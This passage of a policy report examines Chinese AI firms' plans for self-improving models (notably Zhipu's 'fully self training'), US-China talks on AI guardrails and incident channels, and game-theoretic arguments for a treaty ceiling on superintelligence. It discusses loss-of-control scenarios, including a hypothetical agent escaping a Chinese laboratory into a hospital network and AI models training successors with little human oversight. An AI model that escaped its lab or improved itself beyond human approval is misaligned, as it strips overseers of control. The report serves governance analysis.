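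The levels measure who controls the process, not how much it achieves. A small program that rewrites its own search method could count as Level 5 even if it never produces a useful model, while a company whose AI does nearly all the research could rank lower if people designed the process. ASI-Evolve would probably be at Level 2, because it chooses the fixes within a process that people set up. The roadmap treats sustained gains from one model generation to the next as an open problem, so even the Level 5 papers do not describe a working intelligence explosion.

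The oversight they describe meets only part of the Beijing red line's requirement for human "approval and assistance". People who can veto a release can withhold approval, but at Level 5 they might assist only by setting a goal and supplying chips. Self-improvement is a milestone in the roadmap, whereas under OpenAI's safety policy, fully automated AI research is a reason to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

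The roadmap's levels also differ from the five regulatory tiers proposed in the *Economic Observer* essay of July 2026. To meet that essay's standard for full self-improvement, a system must find a weakness, propose a change, make it and pass an independent evaluation, and it must need less human help each time. The essay classes every public example so far as only partial or weak self-improvement.

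### Zhipu's plan for a self-training model

Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, announced a two-year plan called "Touch High" in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026. National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026) reports that the company would aim directly for the next stage of AGI rather than pursue short-term revenue from applications. The plan covers long tasks, teams of AI agents, "fully self training" and safety. For self-training, Tang wanted models to learn by competing with one another and to rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox. The physical limits of human engineers would then no longer restrict how fast the models evolve.

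The company gave a more exact definition in a stock exchange filing in September, when it raised about HK$39.3 billion. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, an article on the filing, "fully self training" means that the next GLM model will train in environments built by the previous one. It has three parts:

- Models generate and filter their own training data, using self-play, automatic checks, reviews by other models and human spot checks.
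- Agents turn real-world work into training tasks, write the programs that check the answers, and test whether each task can be solved.
- Models help to write and improve the software on which they train and run.

Zhipu assigned about 60% of the money to this system, the next GLM model and the computing power they need. The filing does not give a separate figure for self-training.

On 17 September Tang reported the first result: an agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of moving a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto Chinese-made chips within two weeks. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) says the system's throughput, the amount of text it can process in a given time, tripled on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) gives the increase as 3.2 times.

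This made the model faster and cheaper to run, but not more intelligent. It could still speed up the development of the next model, since reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks. Tang said that full self-improvement was far off, but that a minimal loop was running, in which the model improves the system that runs it. He considered the layered automatic checks that his team had built for the agent to be the real breakthrough. People therefore still built the part of the process that decides whether a change is an improvement.

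People also directed Zhipu's other recent progress. GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all use one base model, which the company finished in January, when its staff also planned the later rounds of training. In National Business Daily's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026), a report on the company's August results meeting, executive Liu Debing lists five stages of development: chat, coding, agents, co-working and autonomous AI. Zhipu places itself between coding and the next two stages. The report's headline gives "self-evolution" as the aim of GLM-6.0, so the company wants to start on the fifth stage before it has completed the fourth.

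### Tang Jie's argument and his warnings

Tang regards self-improvement as a critical path to AGI, as Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports. His statements over the summer suggest the following argument:

1. High-quality data written by people is running out, so models need another source.
2. Computers can check much of the work in software, for example by running the program and its tests.
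3. Models can therefore learn from such work without waiting for people to mark it, and pick up general skills such as planning and recovering from mistakes.
4. Every task an agent completes can become a training ground for its successor.
5. A loop of this kind can keep raising the limit of machine intelligence, and the next step up is AGI.

The first four steps are plausible, and the chip project is a small example of the fourth. The fifth is much less certain because it assumes that skills learned on tasks that can be checked automatically will carry over to tasks that can't. Zhipu is testing this by applying its models' coding skills to cybersecurity, where the models and several Chinese security teams have found 2,436 software flaws. But software flaws are also fairly easy to verify, so choosing a promising research question or negotiating a contract would be a better test.

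Tang also warns that self-improving AI creates new risks for human oversight. In the July letter he wrote that safety constraints must become firmer as abilities grow, and promised resources on the scale of 10 billion (the report of the letter gives no currency) for research into how models reach their decisions. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a commentary on the letter, says that Zhipu added safety because AI's development must be restricted as it surpasses human intelligence. That goes further than anything Tang is reported to have written, and he did not name a level of ability at which Zhipu would stop.

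His warnings have had less visible effect on the budget. The September filing divides the new money among models and computing, acquisitions and business expansion, and working capital. It has no separate share for safety research, which may be funded from the share for models and computing.

Tang's public support for openness creates another difficulty. In July, he told staff and outsiders that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. But if a model could train its successor, publishing it would allow anyone with enough chips to start a self-improvement loop.

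Tang also signed the Venice statement in 2024, which kept the red line on self-improvement. Zhipu's current work seems to respect that line, since engineers built the checks and people inspect samples of the data. The plan in Tang's letter is harder to reconcile with it, because engineers will assist very little if AI's evolution no longer depends on their speed.

### Other companies

MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. That figure does not show whether people or AI choose the experiments and interpret the results. ChinaTalk notes that other Chinese companies had seen MiniMax as purely commercial. Its founder, Yan Junjie, has since announced that he will take no salary until the company achieves AGI.

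Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. The remark makes self-improvement sound like ordinary engineering, which describes an agent that speeds up a server better than a loop that engineers can no longer follow. At the Zhongguancun Forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she told senior policymakers and investors that there was already an "actionable path" to it. Officials have therefore heard companies present self-improvement as an opportunity, in addition to hearing scientists' warnings about its danger.

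Alibaba has the most ambitious stated goal. At the company's cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the destination. He thinks reaching superintelligence depends on self-improvement. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he argues that a model cannot complete the self-improvement loop with a fixed stock of data, because such data contains only what people have already expressed. In his view, AI must act in the physical world and learn from the results. It could then build its own training systems, improve its data and upgrade its own design until it surpassed what it had been taught.

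Many Chinese scientists share this interest in the physical world. Andrew Yao considers robots crucial for AI to understand it, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua expects AGI only after AI has learned to interact with it. A self-improvement loop that relied on robots would be slower than one that ran in software, because robots take time to move and a failed experiment may break something. That would give regulators more time to notice a dangerous change. But ChinaTalk also points out that almost all the leading Chinese companies are investing heavily in coding agents, so the faster loop may arrive first, regardless of what their leaders believe about robots.

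### Whether companies take superintelligence seriously

jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese AI companies are convinced about AGI but not superintelligence fits Zhipu and MiniMax fairly well. Tang and Yan both describe AGI as the goal. Ma, the Fudan researcher, works on the dangers of self-improvement and still finds talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerated.

Alibaba is a clear exception, at least in its stated goals. Wu could believe in superintelligence as a commercial goal without taking its dangers seriously, so the impression may still be right about how companies think about risk. A chief executive also has reasons to impress investors, so Alibaba's statement is weak evidence of how close its researchers think they are to superintelligence.

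The language Chinese companies use is a poor guide to their work on self-improving AI, because their vocabulary has changed more than the work has. ChinaTalk gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which in September 2025 described a system that fed records of its own work back into training and had found more than 100 new model designs in two days. Neither the institute nor MiniMax used the term "recursive self-improvement", but Zhipu used it in a stock exchange filing a year later.

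A ban on trying to build superintelligence would apply most obviously to Alibaba, because Wu has named superintelligence as the goal. Zhipu names only AGI as its goal, but it has published a more concrete plan for a self-improving loop, so a rule on self-improvement would affect it sooner. Such a rule would also interfere with the coding agents that many Chinese companies already use and sell.

### Moonshot's restriction

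At least one Chinese company has deliberately made a model less capable. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse. No Chinese regulation required the removal, which lowered the model's test scores.

Moonshot's choice shows that a Chinese company will sometimes accept lower test scores for safety, even though companies compete on those scores. The restriction still falls far short of a general limit on the model's abilities. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so others can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The company also removed material on attacks, but not the general programming skill that a model would need to improve itself.

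## Beijing's answers in 2026 to calls for a slowdown and for guardrails

In September 2026 Beijing criticised Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, after he called for developers to slow down and for Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Later that month the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warnings. Beijing welcomed the talks, but it did not publicly accept or reject a limit on how capable AI may become in either case.

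### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued on 12 September that investing in safety was no longer enough. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though he expected progress to seem fast even then. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), also includes his prediction that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down.

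Companies that followed a call to slow down would reach superintelligence later, if they could reach it at all. Such a call does not by itself set a level of ability at which developers must stop.

Amodei combined this request with demands about China. He warned, ABC News reports, that Americans and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead, but he also thought pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against Chinese laboratories that distil American models.

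From an American point of view, the two requests support each other. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If they slowed down enough to lose six months while Chinese companies carried on, their lead would shrink to two months. Export controls would slow the Chinese companies as well, so the Americans could slow down for longer and still keep a lead. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called the possibility of China and other adversaries choosing not to slow down the "toughest dilemma" of his proposal.

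The same calculation is much less attractive to Beijing. Chinese companies would lose time to a chip shortage they never agreed to, and they would still be behind at the end.

### What the Chinese replies rejected

One way to tell what a critic objects to is to ask whether the criticism would still apply if the essay had no passages on China.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay on 14 September. He said all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The complaints about confrontation and competition respond to what Amodei wrote about China. "Fearmongering" could refer to his warnings about AI or to his warnings about China.

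Guo more likely objected to the portrayal of China as a threat than to the warnings about AI, since other Chinese officials were giving such warnings too. TC260 published one about self-improving AI that same day, and the minister of state security had published an essay on AI risks the day before. In the remarks that the Associated Press quotes, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

The Commerce Ministry may have been responding to American accusations about distillation rather than to Amodei's essay. According to Stan, the ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, but the Associated Press connects the ministry's remarks to the accusations. A few days before the essay appeared, the FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and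 GPT. The ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

The Associated Press account is more plausible. A ministry would normally answer an accusation from three government agencies, and it could cite that accusation as proof of American policy more easily than it could cite a company executive's essay. In both accounts, the ministry objected to American dominance, not to slower development.

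*Global Times* was the harshest, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" in an editorial. It also argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would significantly increase the risk of losing control of AI. That argument assumes the risk is real, so the paper accepted at least part of Amodei's premise while rejecting his terms. It did not endorse a slowdown on better terms.

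A Chinese-language commentary that Beijing Daily posted on 13 September was just as hostile. It opens by saying that Amodei's proposal seems to call for 反内卷 in the AI industry. Chinese officials use that slogan for their campaign against ruinous competition between companies. The writer evidently thought that the request to slow down sounded respectable, and attacked it as a disguise.

*Global Times* also interviewed three researchers, whose objections differ more than its headline suggests. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) republished the report, which gave it more readers but not the authority of a *People's Daily* editorial. Stan summarises what each of them said:

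- Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei needs China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. This objection would disappear along with the passages on China.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Part of this objection would remain, since a company can profit from a rule that slows its cheaper rivals even if the rule names no country.
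- Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". This would remain in full, because it concerns the power that alarm gives to companies.

None of the three, in Stan's summary, argued that slowing AI would be wrong in itself.

Distrust of Anthropic extended beyond the state press. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September after the company released a new model. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, and he described the industry as fixated on destroying itself. That is close to an argument for a slowdown that binds everyone. But he also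 wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and wanted it to be open and cheap. An engineer with these views might accept a common limit but refuse one designed by an American company.

President Donald Trump did not welcome Amodei's proposal either. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report reposted by ChinaTechNews, says he dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese critics, by contrast, thought the warnings were meant to help the United States.

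Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what cooperation on frontier safety would consist of if Washington wants China's help while restricting its access to computing power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Chinese officials would probably describe that threat as containment too, even if the resulting deal were fairer than Amodei's.

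### The nuclear understanding of 2024

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, before this dispute began. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, both sides described the meeting as constructive but produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about restrictions on their AI industry, including chip controls.

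The two delegations also seem to have had different aims. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, with the technology ministries in support, which suggests Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the meeting more as a specialised discussion of risks.

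Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

The understanding is the best precedent for a Chinese-American limit on AI, but it was an easy case. Neither government had an obvious reason to let a machine launch its missiles, so neither gave up anything it wanted, and neither had to let inspectors into its command centres or restrain a company. A limit on self-improving AI would require both governments to forgo something their leading laboratories are trying to build.

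After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving the AI talks, and the two governments argued mostly about chips.

### "Guardrails" in Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their officials also held talks in New York. The two governments described the results differently.

| Talks | What the Chinese side said | What the American side said |
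|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | The leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI | The leaders discussed "guardrails"; no formal announcement of a dialogue at first |
| New York, 20 September | Officials discussed "AI-related issues" | Officials worked on a channel for serious incidents |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a channel for SI incidents and an agreed new name for AI |
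| Shenzhen, 19 November | Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control | Trump opposed global regulation; his treasury secretary reported an agreement on military decisions |

The word "guardrails" came from the Americans. Asked on Fox News whether the United States and China might agree on some, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about it. He added that it was hard to put on guardrails while competing, but a moment later said "we want to have some guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

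A protocol of this kind would restrict who can obtain a model but would not stop its developer from making it more capable. In his account of the summit on 19 May, as Geopolitechs reports it, Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States should work together on AI's development and governance, and that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue. He did not mention guardrails. The Beijing summit is therefore good evidence that China wanted talks, but not that it had accepted any particular guardrail.

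In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lee traces a shift in Beijing's thinking to Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking skills that the company released to only a few users. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or an excuse to deny China access. They then began to worry that American companies could build such tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. She also expects Beijing to keep promoting AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

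Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum, thinks the risks go beyond hacking to biosecurity and loss of control. He suggests that Washington consider letting China use such models to defend its critical infrastructure. This would be a more direct response than a cap to the Chinese fear that Lee describes, because China's networks are already exposed to existing models.

According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), the meeting helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries, and the long-term prospects for cooperation are promising. "Pragmatic" is a fair description, since the agenda consisted of hackers, terrorists and emergency calls.

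### The White House summit and the incident channel

Four days before Xi met Trump in Washington, Vice Premier He Lifeng held trade talks with Bessent in New York. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says only that the two teams discussed it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the teams discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

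Xi opened the summit on 24 September with the principle from his Shanghai speech. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as saying both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep the development of AI always under human control. In his meeting with Trump, he proposed continuing the dialogue and guarding together against "misuse or malicious use". This second goal was narrower than keeping AI under human control, because misuse covers only what people do with AI.

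The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted Xi's opening remarks as showing "some openness to setting boundaries". That reading is possible, but Xi had used almost the same words in July without proposing any boundary on capability. Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper reasonably understood as opposition to new guardrails, although taken literally it would mean a freeze.

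China and the US published the results of their September talks on 25 and 26 September. Both announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another exchange in or by November. Both called that exchange the "next" one, so they seem to have counted the September talks as the start of the dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version in four sentences, two of them about AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press report, describes the Foreign Ministry's one-page statement as light on details. The statement did include a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

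Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". He adds that it is unclear what kinds of incident would justify a call or what information each side would have to give.

These gaps matter a great deal for self-improving AI. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory into an American hospital's network, Beijing could use the channel to explain that the intrusion was an accident and tell the Americans how to recognise the agent, which would reduce the risk that Washington treats it as an attack. But if a model in the same laboratory started to design its successor with hardly any human help, Chinese officials could decide that there was no incident to report, because nothing had escaped and nobody had been harmed. Even if they did report it, nothing that either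 government has announced would oblige the laboratory to stop.

The channel also depends on each government knowing what its companies are doing, because regulators cannot pass on information about an accident that a company has concealed from them.

The channel could still help despite these limits, since mistaking an accident for an attack could be disastrous. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working groups and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also praised AI's value in global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

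Beijing remained positive about dialogue with the US after Xi returned home, calling it an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The headline gives the purpose as advancing AI, which fits the official habit of pairing governance with development.

### Why the Americans say "super intelligence"

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and in September he ordered federal agencies to replace it with "super intelligence", or SI. The new term covers the same technology, including spam filters and programs that read X-rays, which scientists would not call superintelligence.

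The White House said that China had agreed to the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Xinhua also writes "AI" throughout its report. Chinese officials may have agreed only that the Americans could use their own word in American documents.

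Even if China sincerely agreed to use the term "super intelligence", that would not limit the technology's development. Two governments can adopt the term and both keep improving the technology, as they did when they called it AI. Officials in a dialogue on "SI risks" could devote a whole session to deepfakes and never discuss limits.

The name has already misled readers. In November Bessent told an American audience that "a new dialogue with China on SI" had been established, using the administration's ordinary word for AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report of the speech, explains SI in brackets as "superintelligence". A reader could easily conclude that Washington and Beijing were negotiating about machines that surpass humanity.

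The change could also cause trouble in drafting. If a future joint statement declared that SI must remain under human control, in American official usage it would be restating Xi's general principle about AI, which permits systems of any ability as long as people control them. A campaigner might read it as a special rule for superintelligence. American negotiators who wanted such a rule would have to define the level of ability they meant, because the obvious word now means something else. Chinese drafters do not have this problem as long as they keep 人工智能 for AI and 超级智能 for superintelligence.

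### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, *Qiushi* had published its warning about an "intelligence explosion". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

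This time it was the American president who publicly opposed global rules, which makes it harder to blame Beijing alone for the lack of an agreement. Xi may still not have accepted a limit on capability, since cooperation on safety can mean only shared tests and warnings. A government can also easily ask for international rules when it expects the other side to refuse.

Bessent reported the most definite result. In a television interview the next day, he said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, relies on his statement. The claim is plausible because it extends the nuclear understanding and fits what Xi says about human control.

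The agreement's scope is uncertain because Bessent described it in several ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, this would break a rule on any military decision, but might comply with a rule on launching major operations, because a person gave the order to begin. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the standard the leaders set for nuclear weapons in 2024, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without time to check it is involved but not in control.

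Whichever version the leaders agreed on, it restricts only what armed forces may do with AI, as the nuclear understanding does.

Bessent kept this agreement separate from the race. He said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On 16 November the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Amodei had asked for action on such remote access two months earlier. Chinese readers of his essay could therefore see Washington restricting their access to chips while the US president refused to slow down.

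It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 11 November, Sputnik reported that Bessent had said the governments had established the dialogue and were still setting up the warning channel. AsiaOne's report of his interview after Shenzhen does not mention a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.

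## Whether Beijing could accept a ceiling that leaves commercial AI free

In 2026 the Chinese and American leaders discussed guardrails, incident warnings and military decisions, but neither publicly proposed a limit on how capable AI may become. Any forecast of Beijing's answer to such a proposal has to start from its interests, its stated terms and its past conduct. The ceiling considered here would forbid superintelligence, along with the unsupervised self-improvement that could lead to it. Companies could build and sell anything below it. The case that Beijing could accept it goes as follows:

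1. Negotiators can place a ceiling above the AI that companies sell.
2. Beijing fears what lies above the ceiling.
3. China's economic goals do not require anything above it.
4. The terms would not make an American lead permanent.
5. Each country could check the other's compliance at a tolerable cost.
6. The Chinese state could enforce the ceiling at home.
7. So Beijing could accept the ceiling.

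Beijing might refuse a ceiling that would serve its interests, as governments sometimes do. But even if it did not fear superintelligence itself, it might still want a ceiling to stop the United States from getting superintelligence first.

### Room above commercial AI

No product on sale outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so today's market falls short of superintelligence. The difficulty is defining a ceiling that inspectors can apply before a company builds the forbidden system.

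The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI wrote it to show how governments could carry out the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute had called for a month earlier. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

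| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, more than the draft would have allowed. By the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the cap in mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models and could train narrow ones, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. They could not train a new general model on the scale of V3, so the ceiling would restrict commercial AI.

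Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if negotiators set the cap at a tenth of what they thought dangerous, better methods would use up the margin in about two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient, which is much of what AI companies do.

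Negotiators could instead limit what a model can do, for example by forbidding any system that can carry out a full cycle of AI research without people. Conitzer points out that companies may never face a single moment when they decide to start self-improvement, but that a clearly defined red line could create one. However, a company might discover the forbidden ability only after training a product for another purpose. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and it did so from scratch after one prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several. The resulting model was poor, but the experiment suggests that coding assistants and self-improving systems rely on many of the same skills.

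A ceiling above commercial AI is therefore possible, but a safe one needs a margin, which would probably keep companies from selling some of the general models they hope to release next. Leaving commercial AI "free" would have to mean allowing the sale of today's AI and moderately better versions of it, but not of every future model.

### Fear of superintelligence and the needs of the economy

The best evidence that Beijing fears AI above the ceiling is that warnings now come from Xi, TC260 and *Qiushi*, and have grown more specific since 2024. But none of these warnings came with a call to slow down, and nobody outside the leadership knows whether China's leaders are afraid enough to give something up.

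There is better evidence that the economy can do without superintelligence. The AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, and companies could meet them with ordinary models. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model". According to Asia Times (2026), he said the advantage lay in the number and variety of China's factories and in owners who watch their costs. A one-point rise in a factory's yield directly increases profit. Zhu expected the firms that install systems and retrain workers to earn more than those that make the models.

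Governments also want AI for reasons other than economic growth. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A country whose factories run well on modest models may still worry about an enemy with better ones. That worry gives China a stronger reason to reject a ceiling that binds only China than one that also binds its rival. The economic premise is the best supported of the six, but it does not settle whether Beijing could accept a ceiling on military grounds.

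### An example with invented payoffs

Suppose Chinese leaders must choose between racing to superintelligence and accepting a ceiling. A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how afraid they would have to be to choose the ceiling.

| Outcome | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|
| China reaches superintelligence first and controls it | 100 |
| The United States reaches it first and controls it | −50 |
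| Someone builds it and loses control | −200 |
| Both countries keep the ceiling | 0 |
| The United States cheats without being caught | −50 |

Suppose that a race has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, and that if it doesn't, China has a 30% chance of winning. The value of racing is then:

0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × [0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−50)] = −20 − 4.5 = −24.5

If the United States has a 20% chance of cheating successfully, the ceiling is worth 0.2 × (−50) = −10. Both numbers are negative, but the ceiling is clearly better.

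If Chinese leaders are sure that whoever builds superintelligence will control it, racing is worth 30 − 35 = −5, which is better than the leaky ceiling at −10. If better inspections cut the chance of successful cheating to 5%, the ceiling is worth −2.5 and becomes the better choice again. The two options are equal when that chance is 10%.

On these numbers, a trailing power that expects to lose a race gains from cancelling it, even if it thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe, as long as its rival really stops. If verification is imperfect, the ceiling can still be worthwhile for a power that fears losing control. With a 20% chance of cheating, the ceiling is better once the power puts that risk above about 2.6%, which Chinese leaders could do without sharing Zeng Yi's view of superintelligence.

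The result also depends on how far behind China thinks it is. If China had a 40% chance of winning and no fear of losing control, racing would be worth 10, and even a perfect ceiling would look worse than racing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That suggests China is unlikely to win. But Chinese companies have narrowed the gap between their models and American ones despite having much less computing power, and each success gives Beijing a reason to think it might win.

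Washington would find the ceiling much less attractive. With the same payoffs and a 70% chance of winning, racing is worth 29.5 to the United States at a 10% risk of losing control. The United States should refuse even a perfect ceiling until that risk passes about 22%. If the example is roughly right, the leading power is harder to persuade than the trailing one, which fits Trump's public opposition to global rules.

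### What the example omits

Setting the ceiling's value at zero leaves out who leads below it, which China would care about a great deal. The example also ignores the chances that China cheats, that a race causes a war, and that a secret American project gets out of control. If a secret project had the same 10% chance of disaster, the ceiling with 20% cheating would be worth −13, still better than the −24.5 for racing.

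A more serious omission is that Beijing's best choice of ceiling depends on what it expects Washington to do. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and each project started causes some expected damage to both players.

| Expected damage from one project | Does a second project add as much again? | Result |
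|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | Both start, and both are better off than if neither had |
| 0.75 | Yes | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did |
| 1.5 | Yes | Neither starts, whatever the other does |
| 1.5 | No | Each holds back only if it expects the other to |

If a project causes damage of 0.75, a government gains 0.25 by starting one, whether or not the other does. If both start, each also suffers the damage from the other's project and ends up at −0.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each government would be tempted to break an agreement not to start, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties.

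If the damage is 1.5 and adds up, starting hurts the player who starts, so a government that understood the danger would stop without a treaty. For the current talks, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly suggests "parallel" discussions and actions, in which neither country makes its precautions conditional on the other's. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) supports this approach and interprets the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons the same way. In its account, each government kept people in charge of launch decisions because it thought that wise, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

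In the last case a second project adds no danger, perhaps because self-improving AI will either destroy everyone or turn out to be harmless. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if one is already burning candles, the other is no safer going without them. A Chinese official who thought the Americans would go ahead anyway could reason the same way, and might still be glad to stop if the Americans stopped too. The official would need convincing evidence that they had stopped, but no threat of punishment.

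Conitzer thinks the truth about whether risks add up probably lies between the two extremes. The players in his game are also equals, while China trails, so the game explains why expectations matter but not what terms Beijing would demand.

### China's terms and the MIRI draft

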